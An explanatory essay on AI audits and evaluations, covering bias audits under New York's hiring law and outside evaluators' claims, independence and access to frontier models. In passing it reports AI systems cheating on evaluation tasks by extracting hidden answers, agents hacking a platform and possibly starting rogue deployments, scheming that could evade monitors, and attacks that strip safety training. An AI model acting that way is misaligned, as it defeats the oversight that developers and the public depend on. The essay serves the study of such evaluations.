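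This audit doesn't establish whether the tool meets the threshold, because the data are compatible with a ratio of 0.70, well below it, and with a ratio of 0.90, above it. The interval excludes 1, so the tool probably shortlists men at a higher rate than women. But the samples contain different people, and the men may have had more relevant experience. A paired test, with the same résumés under men's and women's names, would help to separate the effect of gender from that of experience.

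A larger sample of 10,000 résumés from each group, with the same rates, would narrow the interval to about 0.76 to 0.84. The interval would still include 0.8 because the estimate is exactly 0.8, and if the true ratio is also 0.8, no realistic sample will show whether the tool satisfies the rule. If the larger audit instead found that the tool selected 3,000 men and 2,550 women, the ratio would be 0.85 and the interval about 0.81 to 0.89, so the auditor could say with reasonable confidence that the tool satisfies the rule.

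A ratio that satisfies the rule can also hide a large difference in rejection rates when most people are accepted. If a tool accepts 96 per cent of men and 80 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.83, which passes, but women are rejected five times as often as men.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer that relies heavily on an automated tool to choose whom to hire or promote must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The law covers machine-learning tools in general, so it can apply to a language model that scores résumés.

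The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules also don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 that had posted audit reports and 13 that had posted notices to candidates. The rest did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs any other factor or overrides other conclusions, and each employer decides whether its own tool meets that test. Some employers may have had no such tool, or may have posted the report somewhere hard to find.

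Others may have decided that staying silent would cost less. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year, and a bad audit could help someone sue for much more. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

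A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024, covering about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, always in a comparison that involved race. The law allows auditors to pool data from many employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. When there is too little real data, auditors can use test data instead, and at least one generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function.

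The most common problem, found in 83 per cent of the audits, was that the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. The worked example shows how much this can change the result. Suppose the tool also assessed 100 people of unknown sex. If all were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 240 out of 1,100, and the ratio would fall to 0.73. If the tool shortlisted them all, the women's rate would be 340 out of 1,100, or 30.9 per cent. Women would then have the higher rate, and the men's ratio would be 0.97.

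Gerchick and colleagues did the same calculation for the real audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. They acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

The law's measure for tools that give scores has a separate flaw. Auditors must compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that neither this measure nor an earlier version based on average scores can reliably detect bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but the top 20 scores all belong to men. The official ratio is 1, which indicates parity, but an employer that interviews only the top 20 will interview no women.

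The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer protection department had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

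The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted 10 of 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to create a process for finding violations that no one has complained about. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits, so it gains if employers expect stricter enforcement.

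Enforcement may now become stricter. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, and algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities. Better enforcement could expose random scores and missing reports, but the law would still not define a passing score.

### Who decides what counts as bias

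Local Law 144 covers sex, race and ethnicity, but other kinds of bias may matter more to people elsewhere. For the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence first asked experts from nine Asian countries which biases mattered most in their own societies. India's experts listed caste and South Korea's listed physical appearance, both of which an audit that followed only the New York rules would miss.

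In November 2024, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology tested four models, including Claude 3.5 and a version of Llama 3.1, in English and in a language of their own country. They wrote as ordinary users, not as attackers, and flagged 2,209 responses. Trained annotators confirmed bias in 1,335 of these, and 86.1 per cent of the confirmed cases appeared after a single prompt.

Some of the most effective prompts sounded positive. Participants asked which Chinese city was the richest, or which South Korean province had the prettiest people, and the models gave biased answers. An evaluator who didn't know the local stereotypes could easily have read those answers as compliments.

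Prompts in regional languages produced 69.4 per cent of the confirmed cases, and English prompts 30.6 per cent. This suggests that the models' safeguards work less well outside English, but comparing failure rates would require the number of attempts in each language. IMDA also acknowledges that the participants' language skills affected the result. The next challenge, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), tested data leakage rather than bias, so the two exercises cannot show whether the bias has decreased.

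The experts knew their countries far better than a developer in California would, but a sociologist can study poverty without having lived in it. Members of an affected group may also disagree. Some speakers of a dialect might want a chatbot to answer in that dialect, while others might find this mocking. An auditor who reports "the community's view" after consulting three people is still guessing, as the developer was.

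### What a metric can and can't settle

A tool may not be able to satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness, even when people agree on which groups matter. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 400 of the men and 200 of the women are qualified. A tool that shortlists exactly the qualified people makes no mistakes, but its impact ratio is 0.5. To reach 0.8 while still shortlisting all 400 qualified men, it would have to shortlist 120 unqualified women. Alternatively, it could turn away 150 qualified men.

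One response is that the tool is fair and the ratio is misleading. Another is that the auditor should ask whether the job needs that qualification and why fewer women have it. If "qualified" means only that past managers gave similar people good ratings, the standard may contain the managers' bias. The auditor can calculate both measures exactly but can't determine by calculation which should matter more.

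The choice is also political. The US Federal Trade Commission has given up cases based on disparate impact, meaning unequal results without proof of intent. It argues that such cases effectively force companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal, for review, to withdraw decades-old guidelines on unintentional discrimination in hiring.

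Some auditors therefore examine more than the impact ratio. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by people who have carried out audits under the New York law, adds criteria for governance and risk assessment. With these criteria, an auditor could ask who chose the qualification in the example and whether anyone had considered its effect on women.

A stated metric lets outsiders check an auditor's work. An impact ratio under the New York law can never be more than 1, because the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate. Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54 per cent of the audits, which showed that many auditors had used the wrong comparison group. They could not have found this error if the law had only required auditors to judge whether a tool was fair. One vendor claimed that its audit had ensured that its screening features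 "are not influenced by any biases", which outsiders cannot check by recalculating.

Auditors can also incorporate what affected people say into a metric. IMDA plans to use the data from its challenge to build automated tests, so that developers who have never thought about caste can still test for bias against particular castes. The choice of metric is most credible if the auditor makes it before seeing the results, explains who took part in the choice, and reports the results under the main alternatives. In the hiring example, the auditor would publish both the ratio of 0.5 and the finding that the tool had shortlisted every qualified applicant.

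## How developers and outside evaluators design a strategy together

Evaluators who want to set the metric before seeing the results have to agree on it with the developer, which controls the model, the schedule and usually the budget. The developer knows how its system works and what it wants to claim publicly. The evaluators know how to test those claims and have less reason to want favorable results. A good plan divides the decisions between them and records who made each one.

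### From a list of claims to a record of changes

The developer begins by listing the claims it wants to make. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that bears on a model's safety and can be tested with evidence. The claim should name the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions, and its limits. "Our assistant is safe for teenagers" is too vague. "The assistant does not give users under 18 instructions for self-harm" comes much closer, though the developer would still have to explain how it knows a user's age.

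The developer should write the first draft because only it knows what it intends to claim, but the evaluators should be able to add claims or ask for more precise ones. Otherwise the company may never explain what its results are supposed to prove. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* criticizes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for this. Their models often scored well on tests of dangerous abilities, and the companies usually didn't explain why those results still indicated safety.

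In practice, the developer then chooses the evaluators, and it should start from the expertise each claim requires. If it starts from the organisations it already knows, it may end up with several that share a speciality, or with those that gave it the least trouble in the last audit. Evaluators can prevent some of this by stating in writing which claims they are not competent to judge.

Both sides then agree on the scope, meaning which versions, risks and stages the work covers, and on the criteria for judging each claim. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that they also agree on duration, timing and escalation, meaning whom an evaluator can alert after finding something alarming. A developer that sets the scope by itself can, without being dishonest, leave out the most dangerous part, such as a stronger model that only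 its own engineers use.

Before testing starts, the evaluators should also write down which result would count against each claim. The developer can object then, but later neither side should change the rule without saying so. A developer that could choose the rule after seeing the scores would have an obvious reason to choose the one that made its model look less dangerous. METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks before the model's release, and it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. An evaluator could count such a run as a success or a failure, or leave it out, and METR found that the measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating.

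During the tests, the evaluators should decide which methods to use and how aggressively to test. If the developer chose the methods, it might stop at the attacks it already knew how to block. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedding evaluators asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators for choosing reasonable methods that produce unflattering results. The developer still has to help, because outsiders can easily underestimate a system they have set up badly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, which is a poor way to test a model that works through long tasks with tools. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the company gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, its coding software.

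The developer then checks the draft report for factual errors, such as a wrong setting or an outdated version of the model. The evaluators should decide whether a correction changes their conclusion. Otherwise, the developer could soften the conclusion and call it a correction. For example, the developer can use its logs to dispute a finding that a filter failed in 12 of 100 attempts. If it disagrees with the evaluators' judgment that the filter is inadequate, it can say so in a published reply.

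Finally, the developer records what it changed, and the evaluators check the record, ideally by testing again. If no one outside the company checks the record, the developer can acknowledge the evaluators' feedback without revealing which advice it ignored.

### Evaluation, methodology review and expert probing

Outside evaluators make more of these decisions in some forms of work than in others. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms.

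In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to reach its own conclusion about an ability or risk. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged independent evaluations in areas including long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks.

In a methodology review, the developer has already chosen and usually run the tests. The outsiders examine the methods and results and recommend improvements.

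In subject-matter expert probing, specialists test the model directly. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of experts chose biological scenarios and tried them on a version that answers any request, even a harmful one. They scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice, and reported through the company's surveys. Their scores are partly guesses, since someone with twenty years of laboratory experience may not remember what a beginner finds hard.

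### The gpt-oss review

The best-documented methodology review concerns OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it released in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained the model for harmful purposes before the release. OpenAI trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges. Both performed worse than OpenAI o3, an earlier model that had not reached the "High" danger threshold in the company's safety policy.

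OpenAI asked outsiders to review these experiments instead of repeating them because few organisations outside the major developers have the necessary computing infrastructure and expertise. This is a good reason, since a small non-profit's failure to make the model dangerous would have revealed little about what a well-funded attacker could do. The disadvantage is that nobody outside the company repeated the retraining runs to confirm their results. As a compromise, outsiders could design extra experiments for the developer to run, and some of the reviewers' advice had roughly that effect.

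The reviewers were METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data and methods, and could question its authors for one hour. The process took several weeks. METR's recommendations also went to the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that judged whether the model had reached the threshold.

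The reviewers made 22 recommendations and labelled 12 of them highly urgent. OpenAI acted on nine of the urgent ones and two of the other ten.

Some of the changes were substantial. ProtocolQA, an important test, asks a model to find mistakes in published laboratory procedures, so the model may have seen the correct versions in training. OpenAI added training data on this skill and a new test with unpublished material. The new test appears to be TroubleshootingBench, for which scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves and introduced errors into them. Every model scored below 36.4 per cent, the 80th-percentile score of 12 experts with PhDs. OpenAI also updated an outdated virology test and began to report refusals separately, because a refusal can look like a lack of knowledge.

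OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations and published its reasons:

- The reviewers wanted all tests to let the model make several attempts and keep the best. OpenAI replied that it had done this in part and expected little gain from running everything again.
- They wanted to remove ProtocolQA from the danger thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that removing it would leave a major gap, and that broader changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release.
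- They wanted a calculation of how far an open model could help with questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused the harmless substitute questions used in its tests, so the comparison would reveal little.

The first reply is hard for an outsider to judge because it rests on the company's forecast of what the extra runs would show. The second is reasonable, but it shows that the reviewers could improve the measurement much more easily than change the standard.

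The model card gives no reasons for rejecting the other eight recommendations, although OpenAI later wrote that it had provided reasons for the items it did not adopt. Even so, a published list with numbers, urgency ratings and some refusals is more useful than a general statement that experts had contributed.

The case also shows how a standard of comparison can change partway through an evaluation. SecureBio tested the retrained model and found that it generally did better on biological tasks than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the most capable open-weight model. Developers then released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI ran its own comparison with these newer models and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do. Including them makes sense, because an attacker could download them too. But SecureBio's comparison had looked less favourable than OpenAI's later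 one, and readers have to trust that OpenAI did not change the standard to get a better result. The two sides could have avoided this by agreeing at the start to compare gpt-oss with every major open model available on the day of its release.

### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, classifies outside work by its purpose:

| Purpose | What the outsiders do | What they need | Main weakness |
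|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Repeat the developer's tests, review its methods, or check the reasoning that leads from results to conclusions | Full documentation; for repeated tests, a nearly identical model | They stay within the developer's approach |
| Robustness | Apply their own tests or attack the safeguards | A representative model, sometimes one with little safety training | Results depend heavily on the testers' skill |
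| Supplementation | Design or run tests for which the developer lacks expertise or staff | Close contact with the internal team | They usually don't check the developer's claims |

The purpose of the gpt-oss review was confirmation. Most independent evaluations are done for robustness, and expert probing is often closest to supplementation. A supplementary assessment isn't an audit, though it can be excellent work, because the outsiders are doing part of the developer's own job.

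Confirmation and robustness checks can produce different results for the same model. Suppose a developer reports that its model solves 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. One outside team repeats the test and gets 41 per cent. Another gives the model better tools and gets 65 per cent. The developer reported its result honestly but underestimated the danger. A review of the documents alone might have missed this, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that such a review cannot catch errors that appear only when somebody runs the tests.

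The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from a danger threshold, while one near or above it might also need independent methods. This would leave scarce experts free for the most important cases. However, the developer's own tests normally determine how far away the threshold seems. In the hacking example, a threshold of 60 per cent would seem far off until somebody tried the better tools. Developers could reduce this risk by paying for a short independent test of every major model and using the result to decide whether a longer one is needed.

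### Trying to prove a claim wrong

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals their developers didn't intend, has proposed a design that starts from claims instead of tests. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), evaluators try to verify or falsify what the developer asserts about safety. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, which means a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it or its successors:

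1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, somebody would detect it.

Each claim needs different evidence, from training records to logs of internal use. The claims also depend on one another. A model that could hide its reasoning might pass the tests and leave logs that show nothing wrong, so if the fourth claim failed, there would be less reason to believe the second and third.

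The third claim is much easier to disprove than to verify, because one confirmed attempt refutes it. Suppose evaluators examine a random sample of 3,000 work sessions, would recognise any attempt, and find none. When *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence, which here is about one in 1,000. If the company runs a million sessions a month, the result is still compatible with almost 1,000 attempts a month.

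People can't read a million sessions, so developers use AI monitors to look for misbehaviour, and evaluators then have to examine the monitors. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six claims for evaluators to check. The first three are that the monitors cover every internal use, that they would detect a model acting on its own against the company, and that they deserve trust. The third matters because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, which might have the same fault the monitors are supposed to find.

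OpenAI adopted similar ideas in September 2026, when it published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin reports that the first area is the company's safety cases. A safety case combines claims into a structured argument that the company manages the risks of an activity adequately, and it must state its assumptions, its uncertainties and the remaining risk. OpenAI wants assessors to examine whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions, and whether training rewards deception or attempts to get around restrictions.

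The second area is safeguards. Assessors would test whether the safeguards withstand attempts to trick the model, and whether they stop it from giving people significant help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI also wants authorised tests of how AI agents behave around access controls and isolated environments under realistic conditions. The principles would give developers time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it.

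A claim-based design makes a company commit to its claims, but it works only as well as the argument supporting them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. For now, assessors may often find that an argument is incomplete rather than wrong, and the plan should specify what the developer must do in that case.

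### When the company writes the questions

In both Apollo's design and OpenAI's priorities, most of the work starts from the developer's claims. This helps because the developer knows its systems best and can't easily dismiss a test of its own claims as irrelevant. Constantin reports that OpenAI's document also expresses the hope that assessors will "identify risks we may have missed".

However, evaluators who only have enough time and access to check four claims are unlikely to find other problems. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that assessors in the first assessments under OpenAI's new programme had very narrow scopes, and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She considers interviews important because employees "help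 you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

Both may be right about a pilot that had only just begun. But requests to the company are a weak way to discover something it hasn't thought of, because the assessor has to know what to ask for.

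Companies also become harder to compare. If one developer claims that its monitors cover every internal use and another claims only that it has monitors, the second may pass more easily despite having worse protection. GovAI recommends that embedded assessments cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on those agents, and the alignment of models. A shared minimum would stop a developer from avoiding a subject by making no claim about it.

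Evaluators have blind spots too. An organisation that specialises in testing for scheming will probably suggest more questions about scheming and few about whether a chatbot understands teenagers. The simplest remedy is to reserve part of every evaluator's time, perhaps a fifth, for questions outside the list, and to publish any proposed questions the developer refused. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants evaluators to be free to report how their conclusions differ from those of other evaluators and of the company's employees.

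### A plan for an assistant used by teenagers

Suppose a company wants to release a homework and conversation assistant for people aged 13 to 17. It hires three outside teams, and together they write the following invented plan:

| Evaluator | Developer's claim | Result that counts against it | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescent psychologists | The assistant does not encourage self-harm or supply methods | One confirmed failure in 600 simulated crisis conversations | With the linguists: 100 of these conversations use slang or dialect |
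| Child-safety red team | A teenager cannot easily get around the limits on sexual content and drug instructions | Within four weeks, a trick that a 15-year-old could follow and that works on five of ten new accounts | With the psychologists: does a request presented as fiction produce self-harm methods? |
| Linguists and youth researchers | The assistant wrongly refuses harmless questions equally rarely in every variety of English tested | A gap of more than three percentage points between any two varieties, with 2,000 questions in each | With the red team: do stricter filters block questions about sexual health? |

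The rest of the page lists the rules. The developer wrote the claims, the evaluators wrote the third column, and the developer accepted it before anyone ran a test. All three teams test the same version. After four weeks of testing, the developer has two weeks to make repairs, and the teams then have two weeks to retest. The developer still decides whether to release the assistant, but if it does so despite a failed criterion, it has to publish its reasons. Each team also keeps a fifth of its time for its own questions. The psychologists use theirs to study whether teenagers who talk to the assistant every day start to withdraw from their friends, a subject the developer's claims didn't cover.

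The plan also has to define "confirmed" in the first row. A simulated user might ask for a farewell letter for a character in a school play, after several messages that suggest the letter is really their own. The developer will want to count this as help with drama homework. Under the plan, three psychologists decide by majority whether the conversation is a failure, using written examples that both sides approved. They don't know which version produced the conversation.

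The limit of one failure is strict. An assistant that fails in one of every 1,000 such conversations would have about a 45 per cent chance of failing at least once in 600. A perfect score would show only that the true failure rate is probably below 0.5 per cent, and only for conversations like the simulated ones. The assistant could still fail almost 500 times a year if it had 100,000 similar conversations. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers the science too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe, and even a perfect score on this test would leave too much uncertainty to support such a certificate.

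A developer in a hurry is most likely to drop the overlaps. If the red team finds that fictional prompts get the model to produce forbidden content and the developer tightens the filter, the linguists' results no longer apply to the product. The linguists then have to repeat their test, even though nobody found anything wrong with it.

### Judging one's own advice

Suppose the psychologists find failures and the developer asks how to fix them. They suggest new wording for the assistant's replies, the developer adopts it, and the same psychologists then test whether it works. If it doesn't, they have to report that their own advice was bad. Accountants call this a self-review threat, and since 2002 US law has barred the auditor of a public company from designing that client's financial information systems.

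Even honest evaluators who advised on a safeguard will probably test it for the same dangers they considered when giving that advice. If they forgot about teenagers who joke when they are desperate, both the safeguard and the test will miss those teenagers.

Something similar already happens. In the gpt-oss work, OpenAI's model card shows that SecureBio supplied virology questions for the tests, reviewed the retraining method, and evaluated the retrained model. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that a team will examine the alignment of OpenAI's models. It describes this as continuing joint work with the company, including tests of training meant to prevent scheming. Because Apollo mostly tested that training rather than designing it, the conflict is milder than the psychologists'. But a team that once found the training effective might be slow to conclude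 that it had stopped working.

Evaluators should give advice, even though this can lead to them judging their own work, because withholding it would waste much of what they know. The gpt-oss experiments improved because reviewers recommended specific changes, and psychologists who notice a dangerous reply should share a better one if they have it. An evaluator can report that the assistant misses jokes about suicide without designing anything, but one who writes the new replies and chooses when the assistant should use them has designed a safeguard that somebody else should judge.

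One remedy is for the same organisation to assign advice and auditing to separate teams. This is fairly cheap, but the teams still share management and a reputation, and small evaluators may not have enough people. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI, and splitting them into two teams could leave neither with the necessary skills. Bringing in a second organisation separates the roles more cleanly, but it requires another contract, gives more people access to secrets, and means waiting weeks for the newcomers to learn what the first team already knows.

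Rules for individuals are easier to introduce. Apollo Research already excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, and an organisation could apply the same rule to anyone who had advised on the safeguard being evaluated. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols. Cool-off periods work badly when there are few specialists and new models appear every few months, because a year's wait could keep the best person from evaluating several releases.

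For the teenagers' assistant, the developer could bring in two new psychologists just to score the second round. If each needs ten minutes per conversation, scoring all 600 would take them a combined 200 hours. A random sample of 120 would take 40 hours, but if they found no failures, they could conclude only that the failure rate was probably below 2.5 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent if they had scored all 600 and found none. They should also write some of the conversations themselves, because otherwise they would check the first team's scoring but not its choice of what to test.

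## What evaluators are allowed to see and do

The two new psychologists could score the teenagers' conversations using only the transcripts. They would also need the developer's training records to find out whether it had trained the assistant on the first team's test conversations. A developer can grant some kinds of access freely and restrict others. This table lists each kind with a question that evaluators can't properly answer without it.

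| Access | What evaluators get | Question that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, before release | Inputs and outputs of the unreleased model | Is the model dangerous before the public has it? |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning text the model writes before it answers | Did the model fail a test because it lacked the ability, or did it hold back? |
| Fewer safeguards | Versions without filters or without training to refuse | What could someone do with the model after getting past the filters? |
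| White-box | Weights, activations and other internals | Do the model's activations differ when somebody is testing it? |
| Information | Training data, the developer's own test results, incident records | Had the model seen the test answers in training? |
| People | Interviews with staff | Did an engineer object to the release, and what happened next? |
| Time and computing budget | Weeks instead of days, and enough use of the model | How far would better tools and repeated attempts raise the score? |
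| Permission | A right to attack the system and keep the results | Do the safeguards hold against a serious attack? |

Permission is easy to overlook because people can often act without it. Any customer can type an attack into a chatbot, but the company may close their account for breaking its rules.

For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and learned how the companies used them. According to its *Progress Report March* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. Someone who tested only the public products would not have known how strong the internal models were or what work the companies gave them.

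Evaluators also need to work on site to answer some questions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor then worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days to study how the agents had reasoned and cooperated, according to METR's account, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

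### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluators' access to the model from the information and time they are given. It defines black-box access broadly enough to include the chain of thought, versions of the model not trained to refuse, and the ability to switch off filters, because evaluators still see only text. Grey-box access adds limited views of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and lets evaluators fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples). White-box access gives them access to all the internals.

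Charnock and colleagues combine these into three levels:

- Access Level 1 consists of black-box access, basic information such as the topics the developer excluded from the training data, and at least 20 business days. It might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and a detailed description of how the developer ran its own tests. It might suit a model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones.
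- Access Level 3 adds white-box access, full internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data and more than 20 business days. It might suit a very large jump in ability, when the decision to release depends on the result.

Outside evaluators often get less access than even Level 1 provides. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had about a week. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, but they considered Level 2 clearly feasible for developers. They relied on public reports, so some companies may have given more access without disclosing it. They also intend the levels as an interpretation of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it in detail.

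A developer can't always make up for a lack of one kind of access by giving more of another. Even a complete description of the training data may not reveal a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave), but examining the model's internals might. Evaluators with only a week will not finish reading a thousand pages of internal test reports.

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with more access miss fewer dangers, because they can find abilities and faults that ordinary questions don't bring out. Access to word probabilities is one example. Suppose a model choosing between two actions picks the harmful one 1 per cent of the time. An evaluator who runs the test 100 times has about a 37 per cent chance of never seeing the harmful choice, while one who can read the probabilities sees the 1 per cent on the first run. This advantage shrinks if the model reasons at length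 before choosing or can phrase the same harmful advice in many ways.

They also argue that more access reduces false alarms, because evaluators with more time and context can repeat a test that gave a surprising result and look for a mistake. This is plausible, but they cite no experiment that measured it. Deeper access can also create false alarms. A model version without safeguards may write a working attack that no customer could get from the product. Evaluators who test such a version also need information about the safeguards, or they may report a danger that the developer has already dealt with.

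### The argument against black-box audits

The case for deeper access goes back to Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. When they wrote it, outside audits of the leading closed models had, as far as the public knew, relied mainly on inputs and outputs. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Nobody can try every input. An auditor can prove that a failure exists by finding one, but a thousand good answers don't prove that the next one will be good.
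2. The findings depend on which inputs the auditor chooses. A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.
3. The auditor can't examine the parts of the system separately. A refusal may come from the model or from a filter, and the filter will not help if a thief copies the model.
4. Outputs are poor evidence of why a model made a decision. When people ask language models to explain their answers, the explanations tend not to match how the models reached them.
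5. Black-box findings give a developer little help with repairs. It can train the model on the examples that failed, but this may leave the cause in place. Researchers have almost entirely undone models' safety training by fine-tuning them on a few harmful examples.
6. Access to the internals, and to information about how the developer built the model, allows auditors to do better on all these points.

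Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should have more than black-box access when an audit calls for a high level of scrutiny, and that every audit report should state what access the auditors had.

The last step depends on what auditors can do with the internals. One important tool is the gradient, which shows how a small change in each part of the input would affect the output. Instead of guessing, a program can use the gradient to move towards an input that makes the model fail. Researchers produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models, whose gradients they could see, and then trying them on the closed ones.

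Auditors can also look for information inside the model. Suppose they want to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. With black-box access, they can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals on as many topics as they have time to test. With white-box access, they can train a simple program to predict a user's politics from the chatbot's activations. If the program can't, the chatbot probably isn't using that information, even on untested topics, though the program may be too simple to find it.

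The first step, about untested inputs, is very hard to dispute, but it limits white-box audits too. Nobody can yet read a large model's internals well enough to predict everything it will do, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are imperfect and hard to scale up. White-box access gives auditors more ways to find faults, but they still can't rule out faults they haven't found.

The point about separate parts has weakened somewhat since 2024, because a developer can switch off its filters for evaluators who still see only text. Giving auditors information about development may be the easiest improvement. If they learn from a document that the developer hired an unrepresentative group to rate the model's answers, they know which biases to test for first without spending weeks analyzing activations.

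### What outsiders can find with public access

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that black-box tests have the advantages of showing how the system would behave in practice, working on any kind of model, and avoiding some of the risks of deeper access. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and raises the question of when auditors need more. Google went further in 2021, telling the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

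Researchers with only public access have found serious faults, such as safeguards that fail in less common languages and developers' fine-tuning services that let customers remove a model's safety training.

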